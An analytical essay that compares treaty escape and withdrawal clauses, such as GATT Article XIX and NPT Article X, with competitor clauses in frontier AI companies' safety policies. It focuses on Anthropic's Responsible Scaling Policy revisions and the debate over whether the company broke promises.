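# Treaty Escape Clauses and AI Companies' Safety Policies: What Carries Over from States to Firms

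## How escape and withdrawal clauses work in treaties

An escape clause is a treaty term that lets a state temporarily suspend an obligation, on stated conditions, while staying in the treaty. A withdrawal clause lets a state leave the treaty, usually after giving notice. Governments use these clauses in agreements on trade, arms, human rights and many other subjects, where they want other states to rely on a promise but cannot be sure how burdensome it will be to keep.

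Some artificial intelligence (AI) companies now face a similar difficulty. Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, develop models at or near the limit of what the technology can do. Several of them publish a company safety policy, which sets out the safeguards they will apply as their models grow more capable. Some policies include a competitor clause, which makes the firm's own safeguards or pauses depend on what rival developers do. The comparison with treaties rests on a shared worry about holding back alone. A firm that delays a model while its rivals press ahead may lose business without making anyone safer, much as a state that disarms alone may only weaken itself. However, a company writes its safety policy by itself, whereas states exchange treaty promises with one another.

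### Why states write flexibility into binding agreements

Treaty law starts from the maxim *pacta sunt servanda*, meaning that parties must honour their agreements in good faith. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, adds that legal rules, not one party's discretion, govern how a treaty ends. But there is no government above states to enforce the maxim. Monitoring is often weak, sanctions are often weaker, and a state can sometimes stop complying in secret.

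Negotiators also do not know how prices, weapons or alliances will change, what their partners will want in ten years, or which domestic groups will turn against the deal. A government that sees no lawful way out of a bad bargain may refuse to sign, or may agree only to what it was going to do anyway. *Flexibility in International Agreements*, by the legal scholar Laurence Helfer, describes the many devices that states use to reduce this risk. Besides escape and withdrawal clauses, they include reservations (which let a state decline part of a treaty when it joins), fixed terms and rules for amendment.

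Using such a clause is different from breaking the treaty. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, points out that a state that withdraws under the treaty's own terms acts lawfully and publicly, so its partners gain no right under the treaty to punish it. A state that breaches the treaty may hide what it is doing, and the other parties can lawfully take countermeasures if they find out. Treaty law separately allows a state to suspend a treaty when another party has seriously violated it, but a state can use an escape or withdrawal clause even when every other party has complied.

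### An escape clause: Article XIX of the GATT

Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, governments promised one another tariff cuts, known as concessions. Article XIX gave them a way to withdraw a concession temporarily. It was modeled on the first detailed US escape clause, which appeared in a 1942 trade agreement with Mexico.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has administered the GATT since 1995. Its *Article XIX Emergency Action on Imports of Particular Products* sets out the article's text and history. The article applies if "unforeseen developments" and a member's own GATT obligations have increased imports of a product, and those imports cause or threaten "serious injury" to domestic producers of similar or competing goods. The member may then suspend that obligation or change the concession, but only as far and for as long as needed to prevent or repair the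 injury.

Before acting, the importing government gives written notice and offers to consult the countries that export the product. In critical circumstances it may act first and consult immediately afterwards. If the talks produce no agreement, it may go ahead anyway. The exporting countries may then suspend "substantially equivalent" concessions of their own within ninety days of the action, on thirty days' written notice, unless the membership as a whole disapproves. Trade lawyers call this rebalancing. The exporters have broken no rule by selling more, and the article lets them recover roughly what the escaping state has taken from them.

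A dispute over women's fur felt hats showed how much room the escape clause's wording leaves. The United States had withdrawn a concession on the hats, and Czechoslovakia complained. A working party of GATT members examined the case in 1951. All of them except the United States agreed that a development is unforeseen if it occurs after the negotiation and the negotiators could not reasonably have been expected to foresee it. The working party found that a change in hat fashion did not qualify by itself, but that the size of its effect on competition did. The figures were not convincing evidence either for or against serious injury. The working party accepted that the question involved a good deal of subjective judgement, gave the United States the benefit of any reasonable doubt, and concluded that Czechoslovakia had not shown that there was no serious injury.

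Governments later tightened the terms. Under the WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards*, which took effect in 1995, a government must investigate before it acts, hear importers and exporters, and publish its reasoning. A safeguard measure may last up to four years, or eight with an extension, and the government must loosen any measure it expects to keep for more than a year. Once the measure ends, the government generally cannot protect the same product again for as long as the measure lasted, and for at least two years. Exporting countries also face a limit. They must wait three years before retaliating if imports have risen in absolute terms and the measure follows the rules.

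### A withdrawal clause: Article X of the NPT

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). States that have the weapons agree not to pass them on, and all parties promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Article X allows a party to withdraw if it "decides that extraordinary events" related to the subject of the treaty have jeopardized its "supreme interests" (United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The party must give all the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice, which must state the events.

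Nielsen and Simpson (2004) trace the wording of the NPT's Article X to the withdrawal article of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. The NPT's drafters added the requirements to notify the Security Council and state reasons for withdrawing. They kept the verb "decides", which makes Article X a self-judging clause, meaning that the party invoking it determines whether its conditions are met. According to Helfer, most arms control treaties follow the same pattern.

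North Korea was the first state to use the article. It gave notice in 1993 after IAEA inspectors asked to see sites it did not want to open. It cited a joint military exercise by the United States and South Korea and a "lack of impartiality" among the inspectors, according to Bunn and Timerbaev. It suspended the notice during talks with the United States, then revived it on 10 January 2003. Nearly all of the three-month notice period had run in 1993, so the Security Council had only one day to respond and did nothing, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal*.

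Whether North Korea had a right to leave is still debatable. Most of the Council's permanent members apparently thought its reasons inadequate, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT* argues that the right has limits, because the UN Charter empowers the Council to act against a withdrawal that could threaten international peace. That power concerns the danger that follows a withdrawal, so the Council can use it without deciding whether the events were extraordinary. The Council chose not to use it in 2003.

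### The working parts

Both clauses can be taken apart into the same six components.

| Part | GATT Article XIX (escape) | NPT Article X (withdrawal) |
|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment | Tariff cuts that members owe one another | Duties not to acquire or spread nuclear weapons, with inspections |
| Trigger | Unforeseen growth in imports that causes or threatens serious injury | Extraordinary events that jeopardize supreme interests |
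| Judge | The importing government first; other members may then contest its finding | The withdrawing state |
| Cost | Compensation, or equivalent suspension of concessions by exporters | Public reasons, loss of the treaty's benefits, possible Security Council action |
| Time | Four years of relief, or eight with an extension | Three months' notice, then a permanent exit |
| Freedom to bargain | Members may settle compensation and rewrite the clause | Parties may amend the treaty or talk a state out of leaving |

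If one part of an escape clause is weak, the others have to compensate. A loose trigger does less damage if someone else judges whether it has been met, or if a state must give something up to use the clause. Article X has a loose trigger, lets the withdrawing state judge whether it has been met, and requires nothing in return, so most of the restraint has to come from the notice period and from what other governments do during it.

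A three-month notice period is short by the standards of treaty practice. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer 2012) reports that the usual period is six or twelve months. The withdrawing state must meet all its obligations until the period ends, and it remains responsible afterwards for any earlier breach. These rules make it harder for a government to announce its withdrawal and immediately stop complying. The length of the period seems to be chosen deliberately. In *The Continent of International Law*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos finds that notice periods vary systematically, although some scholars had dismissed such terms as boilerplate. Earlier work by Koremenos and Allison Nau, which Helfer summarizes, found longer notice periods in treaties where the parties have a persistent incentive to cheat.

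States can set almost any exit terms they like in a treaty, and can waive them later if all the parties agree. They have also negotiated deals to avoid using escape clauses. The WTO describes how some governments preferred "grey area" deals to the escape clause in Article XIX. In these deals, an exporting country would agree to ship fewer cars, for example, or less steel. The same governments later banned such deals in the Agreement on Safeguards and promised not to encourage private firms to make equivalent ones. States could make these deals and then ban them because they write the law that binds them.

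### Two views of what the clauses do

The favourable view is that an exit clause works as insurance. A government that knows it can leave if the agreement turns out badly will sign more readily, and may accept deeper obligations than if it were locked in. Escape clauses are supposed to do the same for temporary problems such as a recession or an emergency. Some scholars argue that the treaty will "bend rather than break" if the clause is neither too easy nor too hard to use. Helfer adds that a state that announces its departure and follows the procedure, when it could have cheated quietly, shows some respect for the rules even as it leaves.

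Critics expect governments to abuse these clauses by invoking them whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, which may be when the other parties most need them to comply. The harm begins before anyone leaves, because states that fear a partner's exit have less reason to spend money and effort on the agreement. Governments can also use the threat of leaving as leverage. The United States quit the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural body, in the 1970s and 1980s, pressed them to change, and later rejoined.

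Helfer's 2005 study was the first to count how often states leave treaties. It found 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. From 1975 onwards, states withdrew about once every ten days. But only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5 per cent, had any withdrawals. The share was higher for older treaties, at 14 per cent of those concluded between 1945 and 1949. Withdrawal clauses are common. Koremenos and Nau found them in 60 per cent of the 142 treaties they studied, though more than half of the security agreements had none.

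So withdrawal is a normal part of how treaties work, and withdrawal clauses have not led to mass exits. The numbers give the favourable view some support, but less than they might seem to. States may join only the treaties they expect to keep, and many treaties require so little that no state needs to leave. Helfer's data also omit threats of withdrawal, which may change a treaty without appearing in any register. A count of withdrawals also can't show how many agreements would have failed without the clause, which is the insurance argument's main claim.

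He concludes that drafters face a trade-off. If a treaty is too easy to leave, governments will leave for selfish reasons and cooperation will break down. But overly strict exit conditions will keep some states from joining and lead others to violate the treaty when complying becomes more burdensome.

Evidence from human rights treaties complicates both views. Many of these treaties let a government suspend certain rights in an emergency if it notifies the other parties. One study that Helfer reviews, covering 1976 to 2007, found that stable democracies, where courts and voters could hold the government to account, were the most likely to use this option. They generally explained which rights they were suspending and for how long. Governments that faced little such pressure at home had less need for a legal excuse, and those that used the clause tended to give few details and renew the suspension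 year after year. The treaties' drafters had counted on international monitors to prevent abuse, but in practice the pressure against it seems to have come mostly from within each state.

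## What AI companies' competitor clauses say

Holden Karnofsky applied the term "escape clauses" to AI companies' promises in a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. The year before, he had worked on the idea of company safety policies with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The paper is about if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model gains a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if the safeguards are not ready. In the main example, the capability is coaching a malicious non-expert through making a weapon of mass destruction. The developer must then ensure that users cannot coax such advice out of the model, and that terrorists are very unlikely to steal the model.

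Karnofsky doubted that anyone could enforce such commitments on every developer. Responsible companies might keep to them while irresponsible ones gained an advantage by rushing ahead. To reduce this problem, a company could reserve the right to drop its commitments if a developer that was not following them came close to building more capable models than its own. Karnofsky hoped that this was not imminent, because the next generation of leading models seemed likely to come from a few developers that had shown interest in if-then commitments. He thought regulation would have to take over in the long run, as he did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

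Karnofsky quotes more detailed sample wording that METR had drafted. It allows a developer to continue development if the developer has strong reason to think that others are going ahead with comparably dangerous models and has exhausted other ways of reducing the risk. While continuing, the developer would work with governments on immediate limits binding all developers, including itself, and ask for the US government's views. The developer would also tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work is "no longer safe" and that it should answer for the decision to proceed.

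That admission goes beyond what either treaty clause requires. A state leaving the NPT must give reasons, but need not declare its own conduct dangerous. Both proposals are looser than the GATT's escape clause on duration. Relief under Article XIX is temporary, but neither Karnofsky nor METR set a time limit or said when the company must restore its safeguards, so an escape could become a permanent withdrawal.

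### Anthropic's clause from 2023 to 2025

The first version of Anthropic's safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2023), already contained a narrow exception to its main rule. Under that rule, Anthropic would pause training or hold back new models whenever it could build more capable systems faster than it could apply the safeguards they required. It also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

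The exception was in the rules for updating the policy. Anthropic could envisage loosening its restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, and where AI would help with the defence. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as it could.

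An ordinary commercial rival would hardly have met that description. A footnote elsewhere in the policy also ruled out the argument that would be most useful to a company under competitive pressure, that its models may pose a catastrophic risk if rivals' models already do. Anthropic assigned safeguards by comparing the danger from a model with the level of risk that would exist without it, and it left other companies' language models out of that baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom".

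In October 2024 a new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced the emergency exception with a broader one. It applied if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, creating a serious risk for the world. Anthropic might then lower its own required safeguards, on the ground that this would add little risk. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

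The clause no longer required the other developer to be malicious or catastrophe to be imminent. Instead of consulting governments before acting, the company would lobby them afterwards. The biggest change was in the justification, which now rested on marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds to a baseline. That baseline now included the danger that rivals had already created.

Even so, the new text was an exception to a demanding rule. If Anthropic could not provide the required safeguards or an adequate substitute, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), depending on which safeguard was missing. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still presented the policy as a promise not to train or release potentially catastrophic models unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The exception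 was close in structure to a treaty escape clause, because Anthropic had to provide the safeguards until a stated event released it from that duty.

Anthropic does not seem to have used the exception. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which covers versions up to 3.4 (July 2026), lists no safeguards reduced in response to a competitor. Anthropic also has less need of the exception because it can rewrite the policy. In May 2025, for example, it narrowed one of its security standards, which no longer had to protect models against sophisticated insiders. It justified that change by its view of the likely threats and did not mention competitors.

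### OpenAI's marginal risk section

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the most carefully drawn competitor clause. The framework covers capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model has "High" capability if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model has "Critical" capability if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model, and requires them for a Critical model during development too.

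Under the heading "Marginal risk", OpenAI allows itself to adjust the safeguards it requires, on five conditions:

1. Another frontier developer has developed or released a system with High or Critical capability, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's.
2. OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened.
3. OpenAI assesses that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
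4. OpenAI publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
5. OpenAI keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI may relax its protections only after confirming that the triggering event has occurred, whereas Anthropic's 2024 text allowed the company to act when a rival was merely on track to pass a threshold. OpenAI may also relax them only in the area of capability where the rival has fallen short, so a rival's weak cybersecurity safeguards would not entitle OpenAI to relax its protections against biological weapons. Article XIX similarly lets a government suspend only the obligation that led to the harmful imports.

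The fifth condition sets a minimum that depends on the rival's safeguards. Two companies with this clause could not use it to undercut each other, because each would have to keep stronger safeguards than the other. But if a single developer had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet the condition with very little. Most of the protection would then have to come from the third condition, which relies on OpenAI's own assessment of overall risk.

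OpenAI also takes rivals into account outside its competitor clause. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, routinely recommends whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and in doing so it considers the risk already present from other companies' models and any public evidence of their safeguards. The clause's five conditions do not apply to these recommendations. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but may redact or summarise it. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore influence what OpenAI regards as sufficient without OpenAI announcing an adjustment.

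OpenAI's ordinary rule for Critical capability is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The marginal risk section also covers Critical systems, but OpenAI does not explain whether a rival's conduct could end such a halt.

### Comparisons with rivals in other companies' policies

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the AI governance research centre GovAI, examines companies' safety policies. Thirteen developers had published such policies by October 2025, and at least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. Only Anthropic and OpenAI explained why they did so.

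Google DeepMind's first policy, in 2024, had no competitor clause. In February 2025 the company added a sentence under which its adoption of the policy's protocols might depend on "whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This was broader than OpenAI's clause because it could apply to the protocols in general and specified no procedure. Google DeepMind removed the sentence in September 2025. It kept a narrower provision that lets it adjust the security around a model if the model's capabilities do not differ meaningfully from those of publicly available models with weaker security.

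The other three companies build the comparison into how they measure risk. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and a model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if the scenario would not occur without the model. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to what people can already do with other tools, including models whose weights anyone can download. Amazon looks for a material improvement over publicly available research and existing tools, which may include rival models.

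These are competitor clauses only in a loose sense. Anthropic's 2024 text and OpenAI's section each describe an event after which the company may lower a safeguard it would otherwise have to keep. Under a policy like Meta's, a rival's release can mean that the threshold is never reached, so the company has no exception to invoke and nothing to announce. Outsiders would find this flexibility harder to notice than an escape clause, although it could have the same effect on safeguards.

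Williams and colleagues accept that measuring marginal risk is generally sensible, but they object to using competitors as the baseline. They doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a competitor had caused more deaths. They also warn that the policies could interact, so that one careless developer leads several others to lower their safeguards at the same time, or small reductions accumulate unnoticed. The GATT partly addresses a similar problem by requiring that retaliation be equivalent. Of the company texts, OpenAI's comes closest to setting such a limit.

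### Anthropic's Appendix A

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, reorganised the policy to separate what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises, for example, to maintain or improve its existing protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. It recommends stronger measures for every frontier developer, but does not commit to adopting them if other developers do not.

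Appendix A, "Commitments Related to Competitors", sets out when competitors' conduct obliges Anthropic to do more. The table lists the appendix's three scenarios, which Anthropic had not changed as of version 3.4.

| Scenario | What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it then commits to | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and no competitor will soon have one | Requiring a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control | Yes, until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
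| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of the same kind | Matching or exceeding those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has caught up |
| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

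The two scenarios in which Appendix A requires delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which is a very high bar. In version 3.0, the term meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.4 uses a different test, which a model meets if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The test is also met if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, for reasons that plausibly include automated research. In July 2026, Anthropic added that it would not count cases where AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes.

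"General upleveling" has no such threshold and also applies to current models. Like the second scenario, it can raise Anthropic's safeguards in response to a rival's good conduct, while the 2023 and 2024 clauses only allowed Anthropic to lower them if a rival behaved badly. The obligation is modest because Anthropic has to make an effort but does not have to hold anything back.

### The reversal of rule and exception

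A treaty with an escape clause makes restraint the rule and escape the exception. Anthropic's policy did the same until Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the policy's 2024 footnote an "escape clause" and describe how the rewrite reversed the default. Anthropic used to start from a high level of safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not adopt similar ones. It now starts from a lower level and commits to stronger safeguards only if other companies adopt them or if it has a clear lead.

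An arms control treaty on the same pattern would oblige a state to hold back only while it was far ahead of its rivals, or once it had strong evidence that all of them were acting safely. In the case that worries governments most, where a rival is close behind and might be cheating, the state would have no obligation to hold back and so would not need an escape clause. Similarly, neither of Appendix A's commitments to delay applies if one competitor is close to a highly capable model and cannot show that it has catastrophic risk under control.

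The reversal also changes what happens when the evidence is unclear. Under the 2024 footnote, Anthropic needed grounds for believing that a rival had fallen short before it could lower its safeguards, so uncertainty was a reason to keep them. Under Appendix A, a duty to delay arises only if there is "clear evidence" of a lead or "strong evidence" that competitors are safe, so the company is free to proceed when it is unsure. This could matter often, because Anthropic expects that in many cases it will lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement.

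The closest treaty device may be a condition on entry into force, under which no state is bound until enough others have joined. States use such conditions because they do not want to bind themselves alone, which is much the same reason Anthropic gives. But such a treaty usually names the states or the number required, and the parties can see when the condition has been met. Anthropic has to judge for itself how capable and how safe its competitors are.

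Anthropic has some obligations even in the gap. Its unconditional commitments still apply, and it must publish a regular Risk Report that explains why it considers the benefits of its models to justify their risks. If it judges that the industry's overall risk is high, and defends its own decision partly on the ground that rivals' models are already dangerous, the report must also compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can normally approve the report by themselves, but when the argument about rivals plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, must approve it. These duties resemble the notice and public reasons that a treaty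 requires from a state using an escape clause, except that they apply to a company that is proceeding as its policy permits.

Anthropic may also pause when Appendix A does not require it. Readers of version 3.0 found this unclear, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. By version 3.4 it had added that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even outside the three scenarios. This addition gives competitors and the public some indication of Anthropic's intentions but does not commit the company to pausing in any particular case.

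### Anthropic's reasons for the change

Anthropic's central argument is that AI safety is a collective action problem, in which the result depends on what all developers do. Its earlier policy aimed to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whether or not others did the same. The new policy starts from the view that society should care about the total risk from all developers. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued without them, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research. In both February and July 2026, Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

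Treaty drafters often respond to this kind of danger by keeping the obligation and adding an escape clause. Anthropic already had one, so the collective action problem alone does not explain the rewrite. Its other reasons seem to explain more. In a post published with version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) reported that its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. This uncertainty left Anthropic with a weak case for asking governments and other companies to act, and the US political climate had turned against regulation.

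Some of the strongest safeguards may also be out of reach for a single company. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a US research institute, which found that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. A clause about competitors could not have solved this problem, which would remain even if every competitor behaved well.

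Williams and Freund consider what Anthropic could have done if it had kept its old policy and reached a threshold without the required safeguards. It could have paused and, by its own account, fallen behind. Or it could have invoked the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Williams and Freund prefer Anthropic's actual choice to drop the commitment to pause and explain why. Some critics, however, felt that the company had made its earlier promise look more binding than it was. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, regards the move away from an implied promise to pause as the biggest change in the new policy.

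They still see the loss of that promise as a drawback, because a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic thought the danger serious and might have pushed others to deal with the collective action problem. They do not expect the same reaction to a Risk Report in which Anthropic finds the risk unacceptably high and justifies releasing the model anyway. They are also concerned that other companies will cite the change as a reason to weaken their own policies without publishing more in return. But the lost promise concerns them less because they had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause, and because the escape clause had always made the commitment conditional.

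## Who can change the commitment

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 without needing any competitor, customer or government to agree. A state that wants to change its treaty obligations has to deal with the other parties. An escape clause therefore matters more to a state than to a company that can rewrite its own policy, because an exception is most useful to a party that cannot easily change the rule.

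### Two ways of changing a promise

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the default rules for amending a treaty, which the parties can do by agreement. If the treaty has many members, a state that proposes an amendment must notify all of them, and each may join the negotiation. An amendment does not bind a member that declines to accept it. Some treaties set stricter rules. The parties to the NPT have never adopted an amendment, which would need the votes of a majority of all parties, including every party recognised as a nuclear-weapon state and every party on the IAEA's Board of Governors.

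The Convention also lets a state withdraw from a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If a treaty does not mention withdrawal, Article 56 lets a state leave only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice. In 1997, North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no withdrawal clause. The UN Secretary-General replied that it could not leave unless every other party agreed. North Korea later resumed filing reports under the covenant.

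A state can also argue that circumstances have changed so much that the treaty should no longer hold. The Convention allows this only if the change was unforeseen, removed an essential basis of the parties' consent and radically transformed what they still had to do. Hungary made this argument after abandoning a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. It cited the end of communism, the project's declining economic value and new knowledge about environmental damage. In 1997 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, held that these changes were not enough. Anthropic gave similar reasons for its rewrite, including a hostile political climate and inconclusive tests. A company can act on such reasons without persuading a court or a treaty partner.

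Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic publishes the new version on or before the day it takes effect and records the differences in a changelog. The public may therefore get no advance notice, and the trust has no veto under this procedure.

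The trust must approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on the argument about rivals. On paper, though, the board could delete this requirement from the policy without the trust's approval, since it only has to consult the trust.

### Why Anthropic did not need its escape clause

Anthropic used this power in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy. To use its 2024 escape clause instead, it would have needed to show that a rival's conduct had created a serious danger. It does not seem to have argued this, and by its own account the situation it feared had not yet arisen. A government in that position would have had a weak case for using an escape clause. The rewrite gave Anthropic more freedom than the clause would have. The commentator thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy allows the company to be the first to cross a dangerous threshold,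 even if the risk it adds is large.

Anthropic could have kept the old policy and waited until it needed the clause. Karnofsky did not think this would obviously have been wrong, but he objected that staff would have had to work with two incompatible plans, one listing safeguards the company did not expect to achieve and the other listing those it was building. He also doubted that invoking the clause would alarm anyone. Evidence about the danger would probably still be ambiguous, so other developers might conclude only that a company can drop its safety commitments as soon as they become inconvenient. He preferred to explain a change of principle in advance.

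This is a reasonable argument for candour, but rewriting the commitment also removes much of what an escape clause is for. A government that uses Article XIX of the GATT has to identify a product, an increase in imports and an injury, and other governments can dispute each of them. Anthropic gave general reasons for its rewrite, about the industry and its politics. Outsiders could disagree with those reasons but had no specific claim about a rival to check.

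Karnofsky rejects the idea that Anthropic can revise its policy whenever it likes. He began pushing for the new version in February 2025, and it took a year of hard work. He wants some friction to remain, though less than there was this time. But that friction came from inside the company, and nothing in the published procedure requires the next change to take as long.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

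thezvi argues that Anthropic broke promises on which people had relied, and that this will make it harder for AI companies to trust one another and for governments to trust them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objects to the phrase "firm commitments" for promises that a company is still experimenting with. On this view, a promise to pause under certain conditions has little content if the company can change the conditions once they are close to being met. The real condition is then whether its leaders still want to pause.

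Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always had the right to revise the policy, and that it had warned in the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The policy's text supports him on both points. He also accepts that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to pause regardless of what others did, and he holds the company responsible for that impression.

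The disagreement is therefore largely about what Anthropic's staff told people, and some of the evidence is public. In an online exchange about the original policy, a critic complained that it did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, answered that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the commitment to pause and accused the critic of not having read it. Hubinger has since said that he was describing what the policy's conditions were, and that he never said they would not change. thezvi finds this unconvincing on a plain reading of the exchange.

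Other evidence comes from private conversations. Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast", like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. Ruben Bloom, another critic, says that employees told him in 2022 that Anthropic was committed to not pushing forward the frontier of AI capabilities, and offered this as a reason to worry less. After the company moved to the frontier, the safety policy replaced that commitment as the reason to worry less.

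These accounts fit together well enough to show that some employees presented the policy as binding. They are weaker evidence that Anthropic as a company promised never to loosen it, since the written policy said otherwise. It is unclear how many people made important decisions because of what they heard. Karnofsky has seen many general claims of this kind but few specific ones, and does not recall coming across such assurances himself. Habryka agrees that Karnofsky's own statements were consistent.

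Not all the critics think Anthropic should have kept the old policy. Habryka calls it unworkable and thinks the company was right to abandon it, but also thinks people should hold Anthropic to account for having made the promise. thezvi would rather a company give up a commitment openly than break it silently later.

A revocable commitment can still influence a company, so it is also too strong to say that it commits the company to nothing. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's protections against misuse would be weaker without the policy, because many teams had to cooperate to meet a public target on something they might otherwise have neglected. thezvi agrees that even soft commitments did some good while Anthropic treated breaking them as a serious step. But such commitments give much less assurance about how the company will act when keeping them would require large sacrifices, which is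 when a promise to pause would matter most.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up. No rule required the pause, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay on 30 November. In April, thezvi had promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. It is too early to tell whether this pause will qualify. The old commitment covered training as well as release, while the announcement concerns general release. Still, the decision counts against the view that a company will never hold back unless it has bound itself to do so, although outsiders have no say in when a voluntary pause ends.

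### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

The difference between states and companies is smaller than it appears from the amendment rules. States regularly leave treaties, and they also make promises outside treaties that they can take back. Three nuclear powers relied on such promises when they stopped testing weapons in 1958.

In March 1958, having just finished a series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It reserved the right to resume if they did not. Both countries went ahead with their planned tests. That summer, experts from East and West met in Geneva and concluded that a network of monitoring stations could detect most nuclear explosions. On 22 August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of treaty negotiations, provided that the Soviet Union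 did not test either. Britain made a similar offer.

The three governments began the moratorium without signing anything. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September, citing the Western tests, and exploded two more devices in early November, after the negotiations had opened. Eisenhower said this released the United States from its offer, but that it would keep to the suspension for the time being. The Soviet Union then stopped testing.

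In August 1959 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union restated their pledges not to test nuclear weapons, each on different terms. The United States extended its suspension to the end of the year. Britain would not test while the talks were making useful progress. The Soviet Union would not test unless "the Western powers" did. The talks then stalled over whether inspectors could tell small underground explosions from earthquakes. On 29 December Eisenhower announced that the American moratorium would expire two days later. He said the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would not do so without announcing it in advance. From then on the only American promise was to give notice, and Eisenhower did not say how much.

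France had made no pledge and was not taking part in the talks. It exploded its first nuclear device in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960, and three more by the end of April 1961. The Soviet government protested that a member of the Western alliance was testing while the others held back, and warned that it might have to resume testing. It was debatable whether France was one of "the Western powers", and no agreed text or court could settle the question.

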